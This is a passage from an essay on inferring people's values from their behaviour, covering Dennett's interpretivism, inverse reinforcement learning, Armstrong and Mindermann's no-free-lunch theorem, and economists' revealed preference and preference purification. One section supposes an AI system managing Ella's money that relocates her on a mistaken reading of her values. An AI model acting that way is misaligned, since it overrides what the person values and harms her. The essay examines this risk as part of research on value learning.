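Dennett then has them interpret a woman, Ella. They agree on the general shape of her beliefs and desires but simplify it differently, so some of their predictions differ. In the most dramatic case, Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones disagrees. Dennett thinks that even if Brown is right, it doesn't follow that he understood her better, because Jones can attribute his error to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. If each of them is right in some of these disagreements,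 and neither can find anything in his mistakes that would improve his account, then according to Dennett no deeper fact determines which of them has described her real beliefs.

Dennett grants that somebody who examined the physical details closely enough might have foreseen what Ella would do, but says that such a person would have switched from the intentional stance to the design or physical stance. He also allows that an interpretation can be plainly wrong, for instance when defending it requires one far-fetched story after another.

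In a later essay, *Indeterminism and Antirealism*, Davidson replies that we can't predict anything from a list of someone's attitudes without a psychological theory, and that two people who attribute the same attitudes can predict different actions because they hold different theories. So the bets alone don't show that Brown and Jones have equally good but incompatible accounts of Ella's mind. This is a good reply to the argument from betting, but it doesn't rule out such a tie. If Brown attributes to Ella a wish to die and Jones doesn't, no formula like 1.8u + 32 will convert one account into the other.

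### A mistake or another value?

When interpreters attribute values, the "noise" is often what people call irrationality. Suppose Ella is saving for a flat. She puts money aside most months, but now and then she spends a month's savings on a dinner for her friends, and the next morning she says she shouldn't have. Jones thinks she values the flat and the dinners are lapses of self-control. Brown thinks she also values hospitality, and that what she says the next morning only expresses tiredness and embarrassment. Jones therefore treats the dinners as noise and her stated regret as evidence of her values, while Brown does the opposite.

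Brown and Jones could go on disagreeing even if they made all the same predictions. In a footnote, Dennett describes two people who agree on everything a machine will do but take it for two different Turing machines, which are idealised computers that follow fixed rules. Both think the machine sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which actions are errors. Dennett says there is no answer to the question of which Turing machine it really is. Brown and Jones might likewise agree on the date of every dinner Ella will give and still disagree about whether she is making a mistake.

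The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to help Ella, because Jones's account is a reason to hide her bank card before the weekend and Brown's is a reason to come early and help with the cooking. It would not matter to Jones and Brown as gamblers. Formal work on pairs of planners and reward functions shows that the problem is general.

### How rare are these cases?

In *True Believers*, Dennett said that radically different, equally good interpretations are metaphysically important but "practically negligible" for human beings. He starts with a thermostat, whose mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment, so little ties its states to temperature in particular. If the thermostat could also see people shivering, had some knowledge of geography and had to buy its own fuel, far fewer interpretations would fit. People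 have so many connections to their surroundings that almost no alternative interpretation would work. Dennett compares this to deciphering a coded message, a comparison he borrows from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer the message is, the smaller the chance that someone can decipher it in two unrelated ways.

This is a strong argument against reading Ella's whole life as being about something else. It is much weaker against Brown and Jones, whose interpretations agree about nearly everything. Two decipherings can both fit a very long text if they differ in only a few words. Dennett himself says that when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, even in mild and familiar ways, there is no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires they have. People like Ella, or the smoker who says she values her health, are not rare.

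The research Curry cites on how differently people interpret the same behaviour is evidence that interpreters often disagree, but not that their interpretations are often equally good. People have cruder models of outsiders than of members of their own group, so some of these disagreements probably come from one side's ignorance or prejudice.

Lewis was more confident than Dennett that radical ties don't occur. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that if two radically different interpretations ever satisfied all his constraints, this would only show that he had not yet found them all. His view reflects what he wanted from a theory of interpretation, but it is not evidence about people. Dennett's claim is probably right about radical differences. Nobody has measured how often smaller ties occur, but they seem most likely where a person's values conflict, which is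 also where she is most likely to want help.

### Acting on one interpretation

Brown and Jones only bet on Ella. Suppose instead that an AI system manages her money and accepts Jones's interpretation. If it can only remind her to pay the rent, it will act much like a system that accepts Brown's. A more powerful system might find her a job in a cheap town far from everyone she knows, where she could buy a flat within a year. That is an excellent plan on Jones's interpretation, but on Brown's it takes away something she values. Her past choices don't favour either verdict, since she has never had such an option.

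The mathematics of reward gives a general reason to expect this. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, positive rescaling and adding a potential are the only changes to a reward function that are guaranteed not to change which course of action is best. So the same actions can be best under two reward functions in every situation an interpreter has observed, but different actions can be best in a new situation. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) therefore judges how serious an ambiguity is by how the learned reward will be used. For example, an ambiguity that is negligible for a reminder service may be serious for a system that can rearrange Ella's life.

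Dennett's account supports a similar conclusion. He says that the choice between a simple, noisy pattern and a complicated, more accurate one depends partly on how dangerous errors are. A powerful system therefore has more reason than a gambler to look for order in the noise. But if the two interpretations are equally good, Dennett leaves the choice to the observer's practical purposes. That is reasonable for gamblers, who lose their own money when they are wrong, but the system's mistakes would harm Ella.

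The system would also change the evidence. If it moved her savings out of reach, the dinners would stop, and her behaviour would fit Jones's interpretation better than before.

The system could ask her about the town first, or suggest that she spend a month there. If she has a settled attitude to leaving her friends, this may well reveal it, and the problem was only underdetermination. But she might say yes on the morning after a dinner and no on the evening of the next one, with neither answer more truly hers. Asking her again would then only produce more of both answers. The system could not tell in advance which situation it was in from her past behaviour alone.

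## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from rationality

Over ten working days, a woman at a canteen takes cake seven times and salad three times. To work out how much she values each, an observer needs a rule that connects what she values with what she picks. On one common rule, her chance of taking cake is

1 / (1 + exp(−bD)),

where D is how much more she values cake than salad and b is how reliably she acts on her values. If b is large, she nearly always takes what she values more. If b is 0, she might as well toss a coin, and if b is negative, she tends to take what she values less.

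For the formula to give 7 in 10, bD has to be about 0.85. Her choices fix nothing else, so these three accounts fit equally well:

| b | D | What the account amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | She mildly prefers cake and acts on her preference fairly reliably |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | She much prefers cake but is bad at acting on her preference |
| −1 | −0.85 | She prefers salad but usually takes the cake anyway |

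Ten more years of lunches would give a better estimate of bD, but they wouldn't separate b from D.

If she were equally reliable in everything, the first two accounts would differ only in scale. But suppose she is careful with money, and her purchases show that one unit of value is worth £1 to her. Then having cake rather than salad is worth 85p to her on the first account and £8.50 on the second. This difference matters to an assistant deciding whether to pay for a delivery when the canteen runs out of cake. On the third account, the assistant should bring her salad instead.

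### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from what an agent does. Copying the agent is often easier, but a reward function can also be applied to situations where nobody has seen the agent act, and a copy is of little use there. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

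All such methods need a planner, a description of how the agent gets from a reward function to behaviour. The cake formula is a simple planner, and researchers call an agent who follows it with a positive b "Boltzmann-rational" or noisily rational. According to Rawat and Rust, economists use the same formula but explain the randomness differently. In the economists' version, the three salads were not mistakes, because every day the woman takes what she wants most, and what she wants varies with things the observer can't see, such as how hungry she is.

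### Compatible pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming a planner. They give the observer every advantage by supposing that she already knows the person's complete policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. No further experiment could teach her anything about the person's behaviour. Their definitions are:

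- A reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state.
- A policy π picks an action in each state.
- A planner p turns any reward function into a policy. All the person's rationality, biases and errors belong to the planner.
- A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. They prove it in one line by choosing a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour does not rule out any reward function. They call this a "no free lunch" result, after earlier theorems showing that no method of learning or optimisation beats the others without assumptions about the problem.

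They then consider an AI that has to act for the person. The regret of a policy is how much less reward it collects than the best policy would. Using a result from Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the AI does, there is a reward function on which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible. The AI can't rule out that reward function, because the person's behaviour is compatible with every reward function.

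This differs from the ambiguity researchers already knew about, such as the kind potentials create. If the agent is perfectly rational, an observer can remove that ambiguity, apart from harmless rescaling, by watching the agent in enough different environments. When the planner is unknown, watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because π already covers its behaviour in all of them.

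### Three degenerate pairs

Some compatible pairs are absurd, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. They construct three that fit any policy whatsoever:

- **Indifferent.** The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner produces π regardless. The person wants nothing and does what she does anyway.
- **Fully rational.** The reward function gives 1 to whatever action she takes and 0 to the others, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. She wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake.
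- **Fully anti-rational.** The reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. She does the wrong thing every time.

An assistant that accepted the indifferent pair would have no reason to do anything for her. One that accepted the fully rational pair would conclude that she wanted to miss the trains she was going to miss, and would help her miss them. One that accepted the anti-rational pair would try to get her to do something other than what she does.

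These rewards fit the behaviour only because an equally strange planner compensates for them, just as strange beliefs compensate for the craving in Lewis's example of a person who wants a saucer of mud. The paper's main result is that a preference for simple explanations (Occam's razor) does not exclude these rewards, even though they look contrived and such a preference often helps learners get around no-free-lunch theorems elsewhere in machine learning.

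### Why simplicity does not exclude them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. The proof for the indifferent pair follows.

1. Take the simplest pair compatible with π, and call it (p\*, R\*). The shortest program that produces it has length K(p\*, R\*).
2. Add an instruction to apply p\* to R\*. Since the pair is compatible, the result is π.
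3. Add an instruction to build a planner that ignores its input and returns π, and put a reward function of zero beside it.

The longer program produces the indifferent pair. If the added instructions take c bits, then

K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(p\*, R\*) + c.

No pair compatible with π is simpler than (p\*, R\*), so the indifferent pair is within c bits of the minimum. For the fully rational pair, step 3 instead turns π into the reward function that assigns 1 to her actions, and adds a planner that picks the best-scoring action. That planner is a short loop in most programming languages. The anti-rational pair needs only a couple more minus signs.

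The same method applies to the account of her that everyone would consider sensible. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with a reward function R what p would do with −R. Two minus signs cancel, so

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

If a mother's behaviour fits the account that she loves her children, fears pain and makes ordinary mistakes, it also fits the account that she hates her children, longs for pain and is nearly always wrong about how to get what she wants. The two accounts differ in complexity by at most a few program instructions.

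The reversed account can be quite natural for a single episode, though it is ridiculous over a whole life. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings over tens. Only one hand, the other two tens, would beat her. She calls. Perhaps she wants Bob's money and thinks he probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she wants to seduce him by letting him win, and his confident play has convinced her that he does. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call because she estimates Bob's cards differently in each case. We would normally find out which she wants by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we make many assumptions about people whenever we do this.

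### How much the constant matters

A pair within c bits of the simplest one can still be much less probable. The usual simplicity prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any evidence, halves that probability for every extra bit. If c were only 20, the indifferent pair would start out about a million times less likely than the simplest one.

A serious objection, which the proof does not rule out, is that the sensible account of the woman may also be the shortest way to generate her behaviour, perhaps because her brain contains something like goals and something like a planner. If so, the shortest program for each degenerate pair would contain the sensible pair plus a few instructions, and an observer who applied Occam's razor strictly would always choose the sensible pair.

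The objection is much weaker against the reversed pair, because which of the two is shorter depends on whether the programming language has planners maximise benefits or minimise costs, and engineers use both conventions. Even if one account came out a million times likelier, the difference would reflect the programmer's notation and would not be evidence about the woman.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the choice of programming language affects the rest of the argument too. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair of planner and reward function is the single character "0" and every other pair takes a billion characters. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the theorem to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can carry out steps such as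 applying a planner to a reward function. The restriction is fair because anyone who built the sensible pair into a language would already have to know it. But how to define a reasonable language in general is an old open problem.

A second objection is that the proof shows too much, because the same reasoning applies to physics. One can explain the whole history of the universe with blank initial conditions and a law that lists everything that happens. This explanation would be nearly as simple as the simplest correct theory, and physicists still rely on Occam's razor. But physicists mostly want to know what would happen under various conditions, and they can use experiments to choose between theories that disagree about that. The observer of π already has all the answers of that kind. She still has to decide which parts of π are mistakes, a task that physicists don't face.

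Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a measure that also counts running time would not exclude the degenerate pairs. The indifferent pair takes hardly longer to run than π itself. The fully rational planner would be slow if it checked each available action by working out what the woman would do, but if it is allowed to read the reward function's source code, it can detect that the reward is defined in terms of π and run π just once. The same shortcut works for the third pair. Others have proposed that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. That excludes all three degenerate pairs, but one can build new ones by treating the person as indifferent in half of all situations and fully rational in the other half.

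### Is the sensible pair more complex?

To show that Occam's razor would mislead an observer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be noticeably more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is, and give three supporting arguments that they describe as mostly qualitative.

The argument starts from the complexity of human bias. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair of planner and reward function has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But a person's policy π is complicated for the same reason, since it includes everything she would pay under every anchor. The anchoring effect therefore makes the sensible pair much more complex than π only if the pair contains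 much that π doesn't.

The paper next argues that a sensible pair contains a detailed map of the woman's errors, because one can calculate from it how bad a mistake she is making in every situation. A degenerate pair gives the same answer every time, either no mistake or the largest possible one. If nobody can easily calculate the map from π, describing the sensible pair takes extra bits. As evidence that π doesn't determine the map, the paper cites research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people disagreed about which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, a famous puzzle about gambles. Some of those who disagreed changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If there are a thousand equally sensible pairs, specifying one takes about ten bits.

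This is the best of the three arguments, but it has a gap. Any particular way of generating π, including the shortest, carries information that π lacks. If the shortest program computes π from the woman's goals and planner, then the map of her errors requires no extra information. So the argument depends on how human brains work, and disagreements between people who judge one another are only indirect evidence about that.

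Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple route from behaviour to values without success. Their failure is weak evidence that no such route exists, because nobody has ever had a person's complete policy to work from, and no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

The first theorem and the result about reversed pairs are solid. The claim that Occam's razor would lead an observer to a degenerate pair is plausible but unproved. A more realistic worry is perhaps that the shortest program for a human being doesn't divide into a planner and a reward function. An observer would then have to decide which parts of the program to call the woman's values, and couldn't use the program's length to do so.

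### Scoring how well behaviour serves a goal

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, has a different proposal. In her 2023 research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a goal counts as a good interpretation of a policy if the goal is simple and the policy is unusually good at achieving it. If we leave out the part about the agent's beliefs, the score of a goal U is roughly

K(simplest policy that achieves U at least as well as π does) − K(U).

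Suppose, to make up some round numbers, that the woman's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe.

| Goal attributed to her | Bits to describe the goal | Bits in the simplest policy that does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doing exactly what she does | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Doing anything except what she does | 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Being healthy and well fed | 100 | 600 | 500 |
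| Being ill and hungry | 100 | 0 | −100 |

All three degenerate interpretations do badly under this proposal, whereas simplicity alone failed to exclude them. The goal of doing exactly what she does takes as long to describe as her policy, so attributing it to her does not shorten the description of her behaviour. The reversed goal does badly because someone who wanted to be ill and hungry could achieve that better than she does by lying on the floor all day.

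It succeeds because it assumes that people are good at getting what they want. This is an assumption about planners that π doesn't supply, and it is close to the charity that Davidson requires of an interpreter. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes an earlier method by Orseau and colleagues, inspired by Dennett's intentional stance, that calculates the probability that a system is an agent and not "just a device". This method also favours simple goals and fixes the planner in advance, by assuming that an agent takes the best action most of the time and a random one otherwise.

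Few people would dispute the assumption when the alternative is that the woman wants to be hungry. It is less helpful for interpreting the dinners Ella gives while she is saving for a flat. If including hospitality adds 40 bits to the description of her goals, and the simplest policy that does as well as hers grows by 60 bits, then the interpretation on which she values hospitality is favoured by 20 bits. Dennett might accept that result, since it favours the shorter description. Someone who thinks Ella could be right or wrong about why she gives the dinners will find this a strange way to decide whether she values hospitality.

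Kosoy writes that there is no canonical way to attribute a goal to a rock, so one can expect a stable answer only for systems that are very good at pursuing goals. She conjectured that a perfectly rational agent's behaviour would determine its goal over the long run, apart from harmless differences, but later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though another version may be true. In practice, an assistant can presumably infer someone's goal exactly only if that person already pursues it perfectly and so needs no help. For anyone else, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of the assistant's greater skill.

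### Working with the wrong planner

Most researchers who want to infer rewards assume a planner and accept that it is wrong in some details. How much these errors matter depends on what the reward function is for. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the inferred reward needn't match what the demonstrator wanted if a robot only has to copy a movement. It does need to match if the purpose is to find out what a person values.

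Inferring a person's reward function from behaviour faces two separate difficulties. The reward function is partially identifiable if several reward functions would produce the same behaviour even when the assumed planner is correct. The planner is misspecified if it is not the one the person actually uses. For the most common planners in the field, including perfect rationality and Boltzmann rationality, researchers have worked out exactly which reward functions an observer could never tell apart and how far the person can depart from the planner before the observer draws false conclusions. These researchers don't expect either difficulty to go away. In their view, no planner for human beings will ever be entirely accurate, except possibly in very narrow domains.

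The canteen can illustrate misspecification. Suppose it also takes orders in the morning. When the woman orders ahead, she chooses salad nine days out of ten, but at the counter she still takes cake seven days out of ten. An observer who assumes the cake formula, with one fixed value of bD, and sees ten days of each kind will count 8 cakes in 20 choices and conclude that bD is about −0.4. On this account she slightly prefers salad and is very unreliable. The account is bad because it predicts cake 40% of the time in both situations, when the real figures are 10% and 70%.

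The choices show that this planner is wrong, but not what should replace it. If the observer decides that the woman's choices at the counter are lapses, she should rely on the morning choices, which give a bD of about −2.2 and a strong preference for salad. If she decides that in the morning people order the lunch they think they ought to want, she should rely on the counter choices, which give 0.85. Another observer might hold that the woman's tastes change between breakfast and lunch. All three accounts can predict her choices perfectly.

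*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists two ways to improve a planner: adding known biases by hand and learning the planner from data. Researchers have added several biases by hand, including impatience and attitudes to risk. Chan and colleagues tested many such biases in *Human irrationality* (2021). Skalse and Abate report that this study found a wrong planner can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the planner gets closer to the truth.

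They also found that a bias can help reveal what a person values. In one of their examples, a person stands near a hole, with a reward in one direction and a larger one in another. A rational person would move away from the hole whichever reward she preferred, so her choice would reveal nothing about her preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she wants more. But observers can infer her preference from this choice only if they already know that she is over-optimistic and not, say, fond of danger.

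### Learning biases from data

Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Because of the no-free-lunch theorem, they could not learn the planner and reward together from behaviour alone, so they needed further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two. One is that the person is close to noisily rational, so the learning algorithm starts from that planner and adjusts it to fit. The other is that the algorithm can learn the planner directly from some examples before it has to infer any unknown reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try, while Skalse and Abate report that it ran into significant practical difficulties.

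Practice examples of this kind are easy to produce with simulated people, because the researchers choose the rewards themselves. With real people, somebody has to say what the person wanted in each example. This is uncontroversial for some tasks, such as trying to win a game of chess. But observers would disagree about what the person wanted in the cases where help would be most valuable, like Ella's dinners.

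A simpler approach is to keep the cake formula and estimate b. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compares three observers of simulated people who are short-sighted or over-optimistic. The first assumes that b is 1, the second estimates b before inferring the reward, and the third is given the true bias. Estimating b first is possible only if something else fixes the scale of the rewards, because the choices determine only the product of b and the rewards.

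Work from 2025 and 2026 has made planners more realistic, but researchers still have to assume one. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people whose odd behaviour comes from imperfect memory. Someone who rechecks a door she has locked may have forgotten locking it, and need not value checking doors. The method infers from a person's behaviour how her memory fails, but the researchers have to supply the general form of the memory model, and they expect the one they used to be too simple for real people.

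*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning how to get what they want. Suppose an observer knows only that such a person will do about as well in the long run as if she had chosen the best fixed strategy. The paper proves that in general the observer can then infer her favourite action in each situation but not how she ranks the rest. To learn more, the observer has to assume something like Boltzmann rationality, so that the person's mistakes reveal how much she minds each option. The paper calls this assumption unrealistic, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every option to make mistakes at the right rate.

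The same choice arises when companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model on a reward function fitted to these comparisons. People sometimes prefer an answer for a bad reason, such as its length. Some earlier methods lower the rationality parameter b for a whole task when the task seems difficult, which also discards the judgements of people who avoided the bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead lowers b for individual responses that seem to reflect a bias. This is sensible, but somebody must first decide that a preference for long answers is a bias and not a liking for detail.

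*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that potentials leave the reward ambiguous even with a fixed planner and unlimited data. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) extends the problem to games in which one player learns another's rewards from how the other responds. The goal there is to find a reward that would lead the second player to respond in nearly the same way, rather than to recover the exact reward. In some games even this is impossible, whatever strategy the first player uses.

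None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and better AI wouldn't either. They assume an observer who can already predict everything the person would do, so a system that predicts people more accurately only comes closer to meeting that assumption.

### What a realist and an interpretivist can both accept

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. People still judge each other's values and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since the theorem also applies to human observers, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. They call these normative assumptions, which are premises about what counts as a value or a mistake, such as that people generally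 don't want to be in pain.

Realists can accept all of this. They hold that one of the compatible pairs of values and rationality is true of the woman at the canteen, and that the theorem shows only that her behaviour does not reveal which one (underdetermination). For them, normative assumptions are hypotheses about people and may be false of this woman.

Interpretivists can accept the theorem just as easily, because they never thought fit and simplicity were enough. Dennett's interpreter starts from the desires people ought to have, and Davidson's starts from charity. For an interpretivist, normative assumptions are part of the interpretive scheme, the rules for getting from evidence to attributions, and they help make an attribution correct. If the right scheme still allows several pairs, then what the person values is to that extent indeterminate. Kosoy takes a similar view. She thinks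 that anyone who asks whether an AI is aligned is already using a model in which people have fairly well-defined values. The model is a useful approximation, like talk of the sun's centre of mass, which is not exactly defined either.

A realist could also try to explain away the reversed pair (−p, −R). In the discussion of *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, an essay arguing that people's preferences depend on how one interprets them, one reply makes a comparison with temperature, as Davidson does. A temperature scale can run in either direction, and simplicity doesn't favour one over the other, but there is still a fact about which of two rooms is warmer. Similarly, (−p, −R) may be a clumsy way of writing the same preferences as (p, R), with low numbers for the things the person likes. It would do harm only if an engineer took −R on its own and gave it to an AI that aims for high numbers.

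This is a good reply for some cases, and it explains why the planner can't be discarded once the reward function has been found. But the third account of the woman at the canteen, with b = −1 and D = −0.85, can be read in two ways. It may describe someone who likes cake, written with the signs reversed, or someone who would rather have salad and keeps giving in. A realist who thinks these are different women has to say how they differ, and the difference can't be in anything either of them does.

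## How economists tell preferences from mistakes

Economists face the same problem when they want to say what is good for people as well as what people will do. For well over half a century, most of them dealt with it by assuming that people choose what is best for themselves, an approach called revealed preference. If a woman picks blueberries over huckleberries, she likes blueberries more, so anyone who chooses for her should get her blueberries. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, economists assumed from the start that the planner was perfectly rational.

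Experiments have made that planner hard to believe in. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes one in which some students said how much money they would take instead of a coffee mug, while others were given a mug and said how much they would sell it for. Everyone went home with either a mug or money, so both groups faced the same choice. But the median valuation was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. Already holding a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but we still can't tell whether $7.12 is too much or $3.12 is too little.

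### Cake or death

Revealed preference needs further assumptions even if people never make mistakes, as Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) show in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*. Suppose a person cares about which options she had as well as what she ends up with. Write u(cake | {cake, death}) for how good it is for her to get cake when she could also have chosen a painful death. Her preferences might be

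u(death | {death}) > u(cake | {cake})

u(cake | {cake, death}) > u(death | {cake, death}).

On this account, a person chooses cake over death whenever she has a choice, but she would be better off having death imposed on her than cake. Asking her which she would rather have imposed doesn't help, because both outcomes are open to her as long as she is choosing. We reject this account for the same reason we reject a craving for a saucer of mud, not because of anything she does.

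A less absurd case is a woman who gives money whenever a charity calls. She may be glad to give, or she may give only because she would feel guilty refusing, and wish that nobody had asked. An assistant that screens her calls needs to know which is true, but it can't tell from her donations alone. In a shorter paper, *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin state the general result, which resembles the no-free-lunch theorem: any behaviour, together with any claim about which circumstances make people better off, is consistent with perfect rationality.

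They conclude that economists always rely on assumptions they can't test by observing people's choices, so nobody should object to replacing the assumption of rationality with a more plausible one.

### Berries and coin flips

Their own method starts with a choice where it is obvious what the person wants. Suppose a woman has just watched a fair coin land heads six times and chooses to bet on tails for the next flip. A correct bet on tails gives her a 45% chance of winning $1, while a correct bet on heads would have given her a 55% chance.

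Let p be the probability she gives to tails. By her estimate, her chance of winning is 0.45p if she bets on tails and 0.55(1 − p) if she bets on heads, so tails is the better bet only if p is above 0.55. If we assume she wants the dollar equally however the coin lands, her bet reveals a false belief. After six tails she makes the opposite bet, and before seeing any flips she treats the two sides as equally likely. The natural explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

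Now she chooses between two arrangements for the next flip. In one, she gets blueberries if it lands tails and huckleberries if it lands heads. In the other, the berries are swapped. After six heads she wants the blueberries on tails, after six tails she wants them on heads, and with no earlier flips she doesn't mind.

Suppose that after six heads she thinks tails is 60% likely, and let B and H be the values she puts on blueberries and huckleberries. Getting blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads is then worth 0.6B + 0.4H to her, and the reverse is worth 0.4B + 0.6H. The difference is 0.2(B − H), which is positive only if she likes blueberries more. So if she chooses blueberries on tails, we can infer that she prefers them, even though a fair coin gives her an even chance of blueberries either way.

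But perhaps she makes no mistake about coins and simply enjoys betting on a change, which would explain her money bets equally well. If what she wants can depend on how the coin lands, though, we can't infer from her choice of berries which she would like in a bowl, because she may just like getting blueberries when the coin changes sides.

Kőszegi and Rabin call such preferences "wacky". They prefer to explain the behaviour by the gambler's fallacy because that explanation is simple, accounts for behaviour in other settings and lets an observer learn more from each choice. These are all good reasons for choosing a theory, but the last is only a reason to hope that the theory is true.

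The method resembles training an algorithm to learn a planner from examples where the reward is known. The observer assumes part of what the woman wants (that she wants money however the coin lands), uses it to learn how she goes wrong, and then uses her errors to learn the rest of what she wants. The method works best when the error concerns a fact that others can check. The coin's odds are known, and so, roughly, are the odds of a person's future choices. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest asking people to bet on what they will choose later. For example, someone who has just eaten may regularly bet that she will order only a starter next time, and then order a main course because she is hungry again.

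Ella could make such bets too, about whether she will give dinners while she is saving for a flat. If she keeps betting that she won't give one this month, and keeps losing, she is wrong about what she will do. That doesn't show that the dinners are a mistake, because she might equally be wrong about how much she cares about her friends.

### An agent inside the person

Many economists go further and try to work out what someone would choose if she made no errors. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the "nudge", use it to decide how a cafeteria should display its food, given that customers tend to take whatever is at the front. They want to make customers better off by the customers' own judgment, which they interpret as what the customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive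 ability and complete self-control.

Infante and colleagues object that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists who purify preferences try to recover the inner agent's preferences, but they don't explain how that agent forms them. The objection doesn't apply to every mistake. Infante and colleagues call it an error when a customer picks a more expensive tariff for the same electricity, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively in a way that cake and fruit can't.

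To test the idea, they imagine a customer called Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit by taking whichever is at the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still find that neither is better, all things considered. He feels Joe's pull towards whatever is at the front, and following it breaks no rule of reasoning. So correcting Joe's errors would not necessarily give him a consistent preference between cake and fruit.

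If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking, and it is hard to see why that ranking should count as Joe's.

Hausman replied that purification needs no inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts are enough to show that health matters more to Joe than sweets, so that he really prefers the fruit.

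In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante and colleagues agree that nobody literally believes in a little agent. They mean that economists assume Joe has a hidden capacity to reach the same judgement in every setting. They then fill in Hausman's story. At the mirror, Joe looks at his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he thinks that life's small pleasures matter too and that people can be too strict with themselves. If he had left his money at home and could afford only the fruit, he would have regretted that. Hausman's facts favour the fruit only if Joe's judgement at the mirror has more authority than his judgement in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which judgement reflects his true self may not help, since his answer could depend on where he is when asked.

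This seems right about the Joe they describe, but Hausman's Joe is a little different. If someone regretted the cake in nearly every setting, including the cafeteria an hour later, most people would see enough of a pattern to say what he prefers. The disagreement is about how many people have regrets that consistent.

A later defence of purification relies on structural rationality, which is about whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she formed them. On this account, Joe's purified preferences are the ones he would have if his attitudes were made coherent with as little change as possible. Suppose he intends to stay healthy, believes this requires choosing the fruit, and knows the choice is up to him. If he still intends to take the cake, his attitudes are incoherent. Replacing that one intention makes them coherent, and this doesn't require imagining an inner agent who reasons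 perfectly.

But giving up the intention to stay healthy would also make Joe coherent, and it too is a single change. The defence relies on general knowledge about human welfare to choose between the two changes, such as that health is usually good for people. This is sensible, but the deciding premise no longer comes from Joe. It plays the same role as Lewis's principles of humanity, which an interpreter uses to judge what it is reasonable for people to want.

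### Which choices deserve deference?

The economist Douglas Bernheim thinks economists can do without the concept of true preferences. He doubts that people have an overall ranking in their heads. In his view, a person has many separate concerns and weighs them against each other only when she has to choose or answer a question, and she may do so differently each time. He therefore asks which of her choices deserve deference.

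His example is Norma, who must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She misremembers what she saw inside, thinks the yellow box holds bananas, and takes it. According to Bernheim, a choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions:

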